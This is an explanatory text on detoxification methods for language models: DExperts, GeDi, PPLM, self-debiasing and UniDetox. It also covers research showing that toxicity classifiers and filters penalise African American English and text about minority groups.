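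A small example shows how this differs from GeDi. Suppose the text so far is "The referee was" and the vocabulary has three words. To keep the methods comparable, we use the expert and anti-expert as GeDi's two labelled models, consider only the next word, and set ω to 2.

| | fair | pathetic | late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Expert | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Anti-expert | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
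| Likelihood ratio (expert ÷ anti-expert) | 2.00 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| Class probability (expert ÷ sum of the two) | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| DExperts, α = 2 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| GeDi, ω = 2 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.27 |

For DExperts, the products are 0.5 × 2² = 2 for "fair", 0.3 × 0.33² = 0.033 for "pathetic" and 0.2 × 2² = 0.8 for "late". Dividing each by their sum, 2.83, gives the probabilities in the table. GeDi's calculation is the same except that it squares the class probabilities. "Pathetic" is about five times as likely under GeDi as under DExperts.

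This is because GeDi uses a class probability, which can't exceed 1, while DExperts uses a likelihood ratio, which can. If the ratio is r, the class probability is r/(1 + r). For words that strongly suggest toxicity, r is small and the two numbers are nearly equal, so both methods penalise these words in much the same way. They differ on words that suggest harmless text. A word that is 10 times as common in harmless comments has a class probability of 0.91, and one that is 100 times as common has 0.99, so GeDi hardly distinguishes them. DExperts, with α at 2, multiplies the first by 100 and the second by 10,000.

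So GeDi mostly lowers the probability of suspicious words, while DExperts also promotes words typical of harmless comments. Raising ω makes GeDi's penalties harsher but does not remove this ceiling. The nucleus step is important for DExperts because an extreme ratio could otherwise promote a rare word that makes no sense in the sentence.

### Toxicity, fluency and speed

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, using the large GPT-2 with 774 million weights. They ran PPLM on only 1,000 prompts because it takes so much computation. Perplexity in this table is calculated on the text each method produced, using a still larger GPT-2, so it differs from the perplexity reported earlier. It is a rough measure of fluency.

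| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of the output | Seconds per continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unmodified | 0.520 | 25.5 | 0.09 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 32.6 | 25.39 |
| Further training on clean text (DAPT) | 0.360 | 31.2 | 0.09 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.0 | 0.28 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.191 | 52.0 | 0.25 |
| DExperts, small experts | 0.118 | 38.2 | 0.19 |
| DExperts, large experts | 0.128 | 32.4 | 0.33 |

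DExperts reduced toxicity the most, and with large experts it wrote about as fluently as the model retrained on clean text. If all prompts were equally risky, its toxicity probability of 0.128 means that roughly one continuation in 180 was toxic, compared with one in 35 for unmodified GPT-2.

Most of the improvement came from subtracting the anti-expert, which lowered the toxicity probability to 0.191 even without the non-toxic expert. Adding that expert reduced toxicity further and made the output more fluent. When Liu and colleagues generated text with the non-toxic expert alone, the toxicity probability was still 0.464. The experts could be much smaller than the model they steered. Small ones, with 124 million weights, reduced toxicity slightly more than large ones but made the output somewhat less fluent. About three minutes of training on only about 650 toxic comments and an equal amount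 of non-toxic text was enough to match GeDi.

The same experts also worked on GPT-3 Ada, a small version of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered only through its online service. The service returned probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, but the experts still lowered the toxicity probability from 0.515 to 0.111. PPLM could not have steered this model because it needs access to the model's internal calculations.

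GeDi's high perplexity probably exaggerates its damage to fluency. Liu and colleagues ran it with its recommended settings, which include a penalty on repeated words that tends to make text less predictable even when it reads well. Salesforce's raters had found no loss of quality. The toxicity scores also warrant some caution. Perspective scored all the output, and the guides for PPLM, GeDi and DExperts were all trained on comments published by Jigsaw, so the methods were tested against much the same notion of toxicity they were trained on.

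Liu and colleagues also asked people to compare pairs of continuations for 120 prompts, with three raters for each pair. In comparisons with each of the other methods, the raters judged DExperts less toxic more often than the reverse. The difference was 10 percent against GPT-2, which they rated equally fluent. This is much smaller than the fall from 0.520 to 0.128 in the automatic measure might suggest, but the two results are compatible. The raters saw randomly chosen continuations, most of which were harmless whichever model wrote them, while the automatic measure uses only the most toxic of 25.

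### Why PPLM looked so good in one test and so poor in another

PPLM had almost no effect in this comparison. It had been the best method in Gehman and colleagues' experiments a year earlier, where it cut the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.48 to 0.17. Neither paper explains the difference, but the test settings account for much of it.

Gehman and colleagues took only 10 continuations per prompt from PPLM. Taking so few would by itself lower unmodified GPT-2's score to about 0.23 if every prompt were equally risky, or to about 0.29 with the uneven risks of the earlier example, 0.5 and 7.1 percent. Either way, the smaller sample would account for more than half of PPLM's apparent improvement. Liu and colleagues took 25 continuations from every method.

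Gehman and colleagues also used a different sampling rule for PPLM. It could choose only from the 10 most likely tokens at each step (top-k sampling with k = 10), while the other methods used nucleus sampling. In *Leashing the Inner Demons*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of such choices on 5,000 prompts for short stories and 5,000 highly toxic prompts. On the story prompts, a smaller k made GPT-2's output less toxic because it excluded improbable insults. On the toxic prompts, a smaller k made the output more toxic because insults were among the most likely continuations.

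Xu and colleagues also compared PPLM with unmodified GPT-2 under the same top-k rule. On a scale from 0 to 100, PPLM lowered the average toxicity score only from 21.6 to 18.7 on the story prompts and from 49.2 to 46.0 on the toxic ones. It also made the text very repetitive, and the measure of word variety fell from 54 to 13 on the story prompts. This fits the poor result Liu and colleagues reported.

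The settings don't explain everything. With 10 continuations per prompt, unmodified GPT-2 would still score at least 0.57 on the toxic prompts, while PPLM scored 0.49. Restricting the choice of tokens should not help on those prompts. Gehman and colleagues also used a smaller GPT-2 and a smaller step size. Liu and colleagues chose their settings by testing PPLM on just 20 prompts, again because it was slow, so a more thorough search might have improved its results. PPLM's success against adversarial triggers is probably a special case. Researchers had tuned those strings to one specific model, so almost any disturbance may stop them from working. A different method, developed by Xu and colleagues, also reduced the toxic share to 4.6 percent on the same triggers.

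Xu and colleagues used a method close to DExperts that needs no collection of toxic comments. They gave GPT-2 toxic prompts, fine-tuned a small copy on the output, and used that copy to determine which tokens to make less likely as the original model generated text. With k set to 10, the average toxicity score on toxic prompts fell from 49.2 to 26.1, and generation took about 40 percent longer.

### Self-debiasing: asking the model to misbehave

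DExperts needs an anti-expert trained on examples of the behaviour to avoid. Schick and colleagues realised that a language model could act as its own anti-expert if the prompt asked for the bad behaviour. Their method, self-debiasing, runs the same model twice at each step, once on the ordinary text and once with a prefix added, such as "The following text contains a threat:". A word that becomes more likely with the prefix probably helps to make a threat, so the program suppresses it in the ordinary run.

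For each word w, the program calculates the difference

Δ(w) = p(w | x) − p(w | invitation and x)

If Δ(w) is zero or positive, the word keeps its weight. If Δ(w) is negative, the program multiplies the word's probability by exp(λ · Δ(w)), where λ sets the strength, and then rescales all the probabilities. In the referee example, suppose the invitation changes the probabilities to those of the anti-expert. "Pathetic" rises from 0.30 to 0.60, so its Δ is −0.30. With λ at 10, its weight becomes 0.30 × exp(−3), or about 0.015. After rescaling, "fair" has a probability of 0.70, "pathetic" 0.02 and "late" 0.28, which is close to the DExperts result.

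Schick and colleagues give two main reasons for not simply prompting the model with "The following text is not racist:". Models of that time often handled negation badly. And people rarely say that a text isn't racist unless it has something to do with racism, so such a prompt steers the model towards the subject. Their own method prompts the model for the unwanted text, then suppresses the words that this prompt makes more likely. The relative probabilities of all other words stay the same. The method can suppress several kinds of behaviour at once, though each one requires another run of the model for every token.

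They tested it on GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2, with 1,225 especially difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and six invitations covering toxicity, threats, profanity and similar attributes. The model wrote one continuation per prompt, so the figures are shares of continuations rather than worst-of-25 scores. Perplexity is again the ordinary kind, measured on Wikipedia text.

| Version of GPT2-XL | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
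|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 61.1% | 17.5 |
| Further training on clean text | 51.5% | 18.8 |
| Word filter | 44.5% | not reported |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 45.7% | 17.6 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 29.5% | 21.4 |
| Word filter and self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 36.5% | not reported |

At the lower strength, self-debiasing did about as well as a word filter, and combining the two worked better still. The comparison with retraining is less informative, because Schick and colleagues used only 10,000 clean documents, while Gehman and colleagues had used about 150,000. At the higher strength, human raters judged 39.0 percent of the unmodified model's continuations toxic, compared with 19.7 percent of the self-debiased ones. They also rated the self-debiased text slightly more fluent, despite its higher perplexity. Perspective flagged far more of the same texts than people did, at 69 and 31 percent,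 but the proportional reduction was similar.

The method depends on how well the model interprets the invitation, and larger models did this better. Schick and colleagues asked models whether a text contained each of six attributes, such as a threat or toxic language, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". On average, the smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance. GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion weights, was right 72.7 percent of the time, and a version of Google's T5 with 11 billion weights was right 87.3 percent. The test was fairly easy, since it used the texts that Perspective had scored highest and lowest for each attribute.

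Self-debiasing ought to work better in larger models, because a model that can't recognise a threat won't favour threatening words when prompted to produce one. The experiments do not establish this directly. Schick and colleagues measured the reduction in toxicity only on GPT2-XL, and when they applied the method to stereotypes in two sizes of BERT, another Google model, both improved by about the same amount.

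Self-debiasing also failed on some of the prompts where it mattered most. After a sentence that quoted a man swearing at a mother "and I", GPT2-XL continued with a repeated death threat, and the self-debiased version with λ at 10 wrote the same words. A threat was probably already so likely that the invitation barely raised its probability, which left Δ close to zero.

### From steering to new training data

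Researchers still use versions of these ideas on newer models. Activation steering, the method from the 2025 experiments with 4chan data, is similar to PPLM but needs much less computation. PPLM calculates a new direction for every token from a classifier's gradient, while activation steering uses one direction that a developer has found in advance, so it needs no backward passes while the model writes.

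LM-Steer (2024) applies a similar correction to each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token. It replaces the embedding e with e − εWe, where W is a matrix learned from toxic text and ε sets the strength of the correction. Task arithmetic (2023) permanently changes the model's weights. A developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on toxic text, calculates how much each weight has changed, and subtracts a multiple of that change from the original weight.

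The subtraction in DExperts also became a general technique, contrastive decoding, which favours tokens to which one model assigns a higher probability than another does. Researchers have used it to improve the quality and reasoning of a large model by contrasting it with a weaker one. For detoxification, the models must share a vocabulary so that their scores can be compared token by token, and a developer may therefore need to train a new toxic model for each family of language models. The best strength for the subtraction also differs between models.

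UniDetox, the 2025 method by Lu and colleagues, avoids this by using contrastive decoding to write training data. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on 25,150 examples of hate speech to make a toxic model, and then generated text that scored highly on

s(x) = log p_base(x) − log p_toxic(x)

Text chosen only by this score is often incoherent, so at each step they excluded any token whose probability in the base model was below a set fraction of the most likely token's probability. They then fine-tuned other models on the resulting text in the ordinary way.

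It is not obvious why this should work, since the generated text need not mention toxicity at all. The argument of Lu and colleagues starts from the weights of the two models, θ_base and θ_toxic. If these are close together, a first-order approximation gives

s(x) ≈ (θ_base − θ_toxic) · ∇ log p_base(x)

The last term is the direction in which the weights move when the base model trains on x. The score is therefore high when training on x moves the weights away from the toxic model, so fine-tuning on many such texts has roughly the same effect as task arithmetic. Strictly, the argument applies only to very small training steps on the model that produced the text. Experiments were needed to find out whether the text would also help other models.

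Lu and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 XL and on OPT, Falcon and LLaMA 2, three models with about 7 billion weights each. They report that toxicity fell in all four, by more than with LM-Steer, DExperts or task arithmetic and with less damage to the models' English. They used the settings they had chosen for GPT-2 on every model. The toxic model had learned from hate speech about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, so they also tested prompts about disability to see whether the effect carried over to other groups.

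A simpler option for developers of instruction-following models is to tell the model how to behave. Lu and colleagues included such an instruction among the methods they compared with UniDetox. The objection about negation is much weaker now than it was in 2021. In tests by Kini and colleagues, prohibiting toxic language roughly halved the larger Qwen model's toxic answers, without a second model or any change to the sampling. But encouraging toxic language roughly tripled them, so the reliability of this kind of steering depends on who writes the prompt.

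## Side effects on dialects, minority groups and text quality

Most detoxification methods rely, directly or through a classifier, on comments that people have labelled toxic or harmless. If the labels are wrong for some groups, a detoxified model may learn to avoid those groups' language along with the abuse. In 2019 researchers found this problem in annotators' labels and in the classifiers trained on them, and by 2021 they had found it in language models too. Most of them studied African-American English (AAE), a set of dialects common among Black Americans but not limited to them.

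### Labels that depend on dialect

In African American English (AAE), "I saw his ass yesterday" is an inoffensive way to say "I saw him yesterday". In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues reported that Perspective gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95 percent and the second 6 percent. They looked for the cause in two collections of tweets that researchers often used to train hate speech classifiers. Crowdworkers had labeled the roughly 25,000 tweets in the smaller collection as hate speech, offensive language or neither, and the roughly 100,000 in the larger one as hateful, abusive, spam or normal.

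Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect with the statistical model that other researchers later applied to the web pages in C4. The estimated probability of AAE correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in the smaller collection and with "abusive" at 0.35 in the larger one. The correlations with the hate speech labels were much weaker (−0.06 and 0.14), so the dialect was associated mainly with the milder labels.

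The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection and compared its errors on AAE with its errors on White-aligned English (WAE).

| Error | Collection | AAE tweets | WAE tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as offensive, against the annotators' label | Smaller | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Flagged as abusive, against the annotators' label | Larger | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Passed as harmless, against the annotators' label | Smaller | 1.1% | 7.9% |
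| Passed as normal, against the annotators' label | Larger | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The classifiers labeled too many AAE tweets offensive and too few WAE tweets. These rates are accurate only if the annotators' labels were correct. If the annotators had labeled too many AAE tweets offensive, the true false-alarm rate was even higher.

*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found a similar pattern in five collections, including the smaller one above, which Davidson and Weber had helped build. The researchers trained a simple word-counting classifier on each collection and ran it on tweets by people whose language was strongly associated with Black or white neighbourhoods.

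| Label | Who assigned it in the training data | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | Crowdworkers (smaller collection) | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Hate speech | Crowdworkers (smaller collection) | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Abusive | Crowdworkers (larger collection) | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| Harassment | Researchers | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Sexism | Feminist and anti-racism activists | 2.3% | 1.2% |

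The activists' labels produced nearly as large a relative gap as the crowdworkers' did, so hiring annotators with expertise in discrimination did not solve the problem.

Some of the difference comes from vocabulary. One reclaimed slur appeared fifteen times as often in the Black-aligned tweets as in the white-aligned ones. Davidson and colleagues therefore repeated the test on tweets containing the same word. Among tweets with the slur, most gaps shrank, and two classifiers were slightly more likely to call the white-aligned tweets hate speech. But among tweets containing "bitch", the classifier trained on the larger collection labelled 7.4 percent of the Black-aligned tweets and 2.7 percent of the white-aligned ones as hate speech.

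Davidson and colleagues had no independent judgements of the tweets they tested, so they could not rule out that some of the remaining gap reflects real differences in abuse. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is equally toxic in either dialect. Neither study proves that the whole gap is error, but only a very large difference in behaviour could explain a false alarm rate five times as high.

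The way researchers gathered tweets also contributed. They often searched for words from a list of hate speech terms. Some of those terms are common in AAE, so the smaller collection contained a disproportionate number of AAE tweets, many with words that annotators called offensive. In the larger collection, 48 percent of the crowdworkers who labelled the tweets were in Venezuela. Its creators did not consider whether this affected the labels, or whether these workers knew English well enough for the task.

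### What annotators know and believe

Sap and colleagues tested whether annotators would label African American English differently if they knew that was what they were reading. They collected five ratings for each of 1,351 tweets from each of three separate groups of workers. The control group saw only the text. The second group also saw the tweet's estimated dialect, with instructions to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The researchers directly asked the third group to consider the author's likely race.

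| What the annotators knew | AAE tweets that could offend someone | AAE tweets that offended the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The text was the same in every condition, so a substantial share of the "offensive" labels depended on annotators lacking information about the author. Only considering race had a statistically significant effect on the annotators' own reactions. The lower ratings are not necessarily more accurate, because three-quarters of the annotators were white and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

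*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) found that Black and white participants rated AAE posts about equally offensive. If unfamiliarity with AAE were the whole explanation, Black participants should have rated the posts more leniently. The finding comes from the first of the paper's two studies, in which 641 Americans rated 15 posts. Only 13 percent of the participants were Black, so the study could have missed a small difference.

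Participants' beliefs had some effect on how they rated AAE. In the first study, those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call the AAE posts racist (a correlation of 0.09). In the second, conservatives rated AAE as both more offensive and more racist. The same beliefs had a much stronger effect on ratings of posts hostile to Black people, which participants with more racist beliefs were less likely to find offensive (a correlation of −0.51). The choice of annotators therefore seems to matter more for catching racist abuse than for avoiding false alarms about AAE.

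In what they call a pilot study, Sap and colleagues also compared the ratings with Perspective's scores. On the anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated somewhat more strongly with ratings from people who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with ratings from those who scored low (0.17). The difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

### Four detoxification methods on matched tweets

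Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) studied the same problem in language models in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. (They are not the Xu and colleagues who compared sampling rules for PPLM.) They applied four methods to the medium-sized GPT-2: further training on non-toxic text (DAPT), PPLM, GeDi, and a filter that generates ten continuations and keeps the least toxic. They trained all four on the Civil Comments data, after removing comments on which the annotators were divided.

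The test used pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in AAE and one in WAE, so a difference in subject matter could not explain the results. Xu and colleagues also collected 1,000 tweets that Perspective scored as non-toxic and that contained identity terms such as "gay" and "Muslim". They then measured each model's perplexity. A useful detoxification method should raise perplexity on toxic text but barely change it on harmless text.

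All the methods the researchers measured this way raised perplexity most on toxic tweets, but they also raised it unequally on harmless ones. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless WAE tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets with identity terms. GeDi's recommended strength, ω = 30, made perplexity nearly infinite, so the researchers used 0.3 for their main comparison.

They also varied ω to test stronger steering. Unmodified GPT-2 already had about three times as high a perplexity on AAE as on WAE, and the ratio rose to almost 400 as ω increased. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the gap in loss grew from about 1.1 to 6.0. That is still a very large change, but perplexity can exaggerate the damage, because a few words that the method almost forbids can make it enormous even if the model predicts the rest of the sentence well.

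Xu and colleagues also asked people to judge the models' writing. The models continued the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect for 30 tokens, and three crowdworkers compared each detoxified continuation with one from ordinary GPT-2. All four methods made the text less toxic, but all except DAPT also made it less fluent, and more than 80 percent of annotators found GeDi's text less relevant to the prompt.

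The results were consistently worse after AAE prompts. For relevance, annotators preferred GeDi only half as often after AAE prompts as after WAE ones. One prompt was about confronting a man who had disrespected a woman. GeDi continued the WAE version with "so I said that she shouldn't wear" and the AAE version with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". GeDi's developers had also noticed a greater loss of quality in AAE, and other methods had the same problem in this comparison.

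Xu and colleagues blame spurious correlations in the labelled comments. Annotators mistake AAE for abuse, and real abuse often targets minorities, so the words that name them appear unusually often in toxic comments. This second cause also explains why early classifiers rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. PPLM, GeDi and the output filter steer away from whatever their classifiers associate with toxicity. DAPT uses no classifier during generation, but it trains the model on comments that annotators called harmless, which contain less AAE and fewer identity terms. Xu and colleagues conclude that the methods' shared data is at fault, because such different methods failed in the same way.

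All four methods also learned from news-site comments but were tested on tweets. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this change of domain explains some of the loss of quality. It could also explain part of the gap between dialects if comment sections contain less AAE than Twitter does. The comparison did not include a model trained further on randomly chosen comments, which would have helped to separate the effect of the domain from that of the methods themselves. The results for identity terms are harder to explain by the change of domain, since "gay" and "Muslim" are not rare in news comments.

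### DeepMind's filters and their false alarms

The DeepMind study *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* tested whether the same thing happens when developers remove toxic text before pretraining. Its standard model had 1.4 billion weights and was trained on C4. The researchers trained three more versions on filtered copies of C4, each with a different cutoff. Removing documents with a Perspective score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 left 85, 57 or 22 percent of the documents, respectively.

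These thresholds are very strict compared with the 0.7 to 0.9 that the researchers recommend for moderating comments. At 0.05, the filter removes a lot of text that the classifier rates as probably harmless. Jigsaw also designed its bias corrections for higher scores, so they may not have worked as well in this range.

The study also tested PPLM and a filter that scored output with DeepMind's own classifier. For the filter, the model generated up to four continuations, and the program stopped at the first that scored below 0.01. If none did, it kept the one with the lowest score. The table gives the toxicity probability for each method.

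| Method | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Training filter at 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Training filter at 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| PPLM | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Output filter | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Training filter at 0.05 and output filter | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| All three methods | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

To check these scores, 49 annotators judged whether each continuation added to the toxicity of its prompt, with at least three people rating each text. Average human ratings fell along with the automatic scores, so the methods did reduce toxicity. But after strong detoxification, the annotators judged most continuations that scored above 0.75 to be harmless. One of them described a beer as "a refreshing brew with a hint of spiciness".

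One would expect any detoxification method that works to raise the share of flagged texts that are false alarms. Suppose a model writes 50 toxic texts, and the classifier flags all of them along with 10 harmless ones. One flagged text in six is a false alarm. If detoxification then removes 48 of the toxic texts and none of the harmless ones, the classifier flags 12 texts, and 10 of them are false alarms. Reducing the toxicity score further would mostly remove harmless text.

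Much of that harmless text was about minorities. Of the standard model's flagged continuations (those that scored above 0.5), 4.1 percent contained the word "gay", compared with 0.7 percent of all its continuations. For the model trained with the strictest filter, 30.2 percent of flagged continuations contained the word. The share of flagged continuations that mentioned "muslim" was 3.9 percent for the standard model and 11.7 percent for the filtered one. One harmless continuation that was flagged recommended a city for "a gay and lesbian weekend break". As a rough check, one of the researchers read 50 flagged continuations and judged 32 percent to be false alarms, 34 percent to be toxic, and the rest to be unclear.

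Human ratings also have problems. The instructions didn't make clear how annotators should treat sarcasm, quoted abuse or rudeness towards Nazis, and annotators agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48. About 62 percent of annotators reported at some point that the work affected their wellbeing more than similar tasks without toxic language.

### What filtering did to the writing

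The annotators rated the detoxified models' continuations almost as grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with the prompt as the standard model's, with differences of at most 4 percentage points.

The loss in quality was greater on automatic tests of prediction. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 50.1 to 34.9 percent with the strictest filter. A standard model with only 417 million weights scored higher, at 41.9 percent. Removing so much training text probably accounts for some of the drop in accuracy, although the researchers saw no sign that the model had overfitted to the remaining documents.

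Average loss per token rose most on the kind of text that the filter had removed. With the strictest filter, loss rose by 0.17 on documents with Perspective scores below 0.1 and by 0.90 on those with scores of at least 0.5. The increase on toxic text is partly intended, but the documents scoring at least 0.5 also include harmless ones that Perspective misclassified.

To see which groups this affected, the researchers measured loss on Wikipedia sentences about actors and about Americans of different ethnicities. The standard model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering increased loss more on the sentences about women. Before filtering, sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group (3.46, compared with 3.68 for European Americans), and filtering raised their loss the most. The filters therefore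 created new disparities and enlarged existing ones.

Filtering widened an existing gap between dialects. The standard model had a loss of 5.53 on AAE tweets and 4.77 on WAE tweets, probably because C4 contains little AAE.

The researchers also used tweets in each dialect as prompts and compared Perspective's scores for the continuations with human ratings. The human figures are the average share of annotators who called a continuation toxic, with standard errors in brackets.

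| Model | Prompt | Toxicity probability (Perspective) | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | AAE | 0.72 | 0.11 (0.04) |
| Standard | WAE | 0.59 | 0.10 (0.02) |
| Training filter at 0.05 | AAE | 0.22 | 0.02 (0.03) |
| Training filter at 0.05 | WAE | 0.14 | 0.04 (0.04) |

Both models wrote more toxic text after AAE prompts according to Perspective's scores, but the annotators found about the same amount after either dialect. The DeepMind researchers took this as a warning against relying on automatic scores. The warning is sound, but this comparison is weak evidence for it because the two measures are on different scales. If every prompt carried the same risk, worst-of-25 scores of 0.72 and 0.59 would mean that about 5.0 and 3.5 percent of individual continuations were toxic. Human ratings of 100 texts per setting, with standard errors of 2 to 4 percentage points, could not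 reliably detect a difference of 1.5 points. The ratings are therefore compatible both with no difference between the dialects and with a difference of that size.

### Why average loss can hide the harm

A large rise in loss on one group's text is good evidence that a method has made the model worse at handling that group's language, but a small rise does not rule out harm to the group. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* shows the second point for filters that act on finished text.

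Suppose the model writes a whole text x, and the program accepts it with probability c(x) or else discards it and starts again. The probability that the filtered system produces x is then

p_new(x) = p(x) · c(x) / Z

where Z is the overall share of texts that the program accepts. Because Z cannot be greater than 1, dividing by it never lowers the probability. Now suppose that even the worst-scoring text has at least a small chance ε of acceptance. It follows that

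p_new(x) ≥ ε · p(x)

Taking the negative logarithm of both sides and dividing by the number of tokens, n, gives a limit on the damage that the loss can register:

new loss per token ≤ old loss per token − ln(ε)/n

Suppose a biased classifier treats every text about a female actor as toxic, and a filter accepts such texts only once in 100 million tries. In practice the system would never write about actresses. But the total loss on an article about one would rise by at most −ln(10⁻⁸) ≈ 18.4, which is 0.037 per token if the article has 500 tokens. Perplexity would rise by less than 4 percent, which a researcher could easily dismiss.

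This happens because the filter makes one decision about the whole text, while the loss is an average over every token. Once an article about an actress has begun, the underlying model predicts its next word as well as before. The effect is easier to see in short test texts, since the same filter could raise the loss by 0.74 per token in a 25-token sentence.

The problem also extends to filtered training data. If a model reproduced its training text perfectly and a filter discarded some of its output, a second model that learned perfectly from the accepted texts would have the same biases as the filtered system and the same small increase in loss. Real training is less exact, so this is a reason for caution rather than a proof about any particular model. The bound does not apply to PPLM or GeDi, which change the probabilities at every token and can therefore raise perplexity greatly.

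### Whether better classifiers would help

The DeepMind researchers thought developers could both reduce toxicity and serve minorities, and they expected that less biased classifiers could ease the conflict between these goals. They also thought it unsafe for a language model to generate a dialect's reclaimed slurs, because the model belongs to no group. They acknowledged that avoiding these slurs would be the wrong policy for some applications.

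That argument applies to what a model writes, but much of the harm is to what it can understand. An assistant doesn't need to use slurs, but it does need to understand users who write in AAE. Xu and colleagues warn that if it can't, these users will have to switch to WAE to get a useful answer, and some may stop using such systems. They also object to models that avoid whole subjects, as Microsoft's chatbot Zo did with Islam.

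Making a less biased classifier was difficult. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on the larger of the two tweet collections and tried several corrections. In one, they trained the classifier together with a simple model that knew only each tweet's estimated dialect, then discarded the simple model. Because the simple model already accounted for whatever dialect could predict, this was meant to make the main classifier rely less on dialect. In another, they trained only on the third of the tweets that were hardest for a classifier to label, on the theory that easy examples encourage shortcuts.

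The last method corrected the labels instead of the training procedure. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-3 four AAE sentences with WAE translations and had it translate the AAE tweets that annotators had labeled toxic. For example, "Retweet if you fuck with this" became "Retweet if you like this", which is what the phrase means in AAE. If a classifier labeled the translation harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless. They changed 954 of 8,260 labels. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84 percent of them on average.

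| Correction | AAE tweets wrongly flagged | Black authors' tweets flagged | White authors' tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Training with a dialect-only model | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Training on the hardest third | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Relabelling | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

The last two columns come from a separate set of tweets whose authors had stated their race. Relabelling worked best on both tests, but the classifier still flagged tweets by Black authors 1.53 times as often as tweets by white authors, down from 1.74 times. Training on the hardest tweets reduced false alarms on AAE but raised this ratio to 1.84.

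Similar corrections for swearing reduced accuracy more. When the simple model's only input was which swearwords a tweet contained, the main classifier's false alarm rate on tweets with swearwords fell from 64.7 to 43.7 percent, but its overall accuracy fell from 94.2 to 89.7 percent. Some of that loss in accuracy may not be real, because the test labels came from the same annotation process as the training labels, and a fairer classifier is scored as wrong whenever it disagrees with a biased label.

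Zhou and colleagues warned against using GPT-3's translations in practice, because the model had probably been trained on little AAE and might add toxic language. They recommended human translations and annotators who speak the dialect. A later study found that Black and white annotators rated AAE alike, but it compared annotators by race. Many Black Americans do not speak AAE, so annotators who do might still rate it differently.

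### Dialect in recent models and moderation systems

The reward models used in RLHF also handle dialect poorly. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) compared reward models on paired texts in AAE, which they call African American Language, and mainstream white English. The models' accuracy at matching human preferences was 4 percent lower on average for the AAE texts, and they often gave those texts lower scores. Training an assistant to score well on such a model would push it to avoid the dialect, even if nobody had labelled the dialect toxic.

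Recent language models favour standard English. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), researchers gave six models real tweets in AAE and compared the probabilities of continuations in each dialect. All six preferred the standard version, for instance "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". Grammatical features triggered this preference most strongly, so removing rude words from a blocklist would not correct it. Activation steering shifted the models towards AAE more than prompting or lightweight fine-tuning did.

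This preference could come from the pretraining data rather than from safety training. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that AAE makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 percent of the documents in major pretraining datasets, partly because filters remove so much of it. A model trained on so few examples might favour standard English even if its developers had never tried to make it less toxic.

The most relevant recent test of moderation systems covers languages rather than English dialects. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open systems, ranging from a keyword list to two current guard models, in eleven languages. The test cases included hateful and harmless sentences that share a slur or swearword, such as an insult containing "queer" and the sentence "We fought hard for queer rights."

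The researchers compared how well each system ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones with the accuracy of individual native speakers. The systems did worse than the speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but remained close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with the Latin alphabet, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages grew. The results show that newer moderation systems still confuse harmful and harmless uses of the same words, although they do not show how often guard models wrongly flag AAE.

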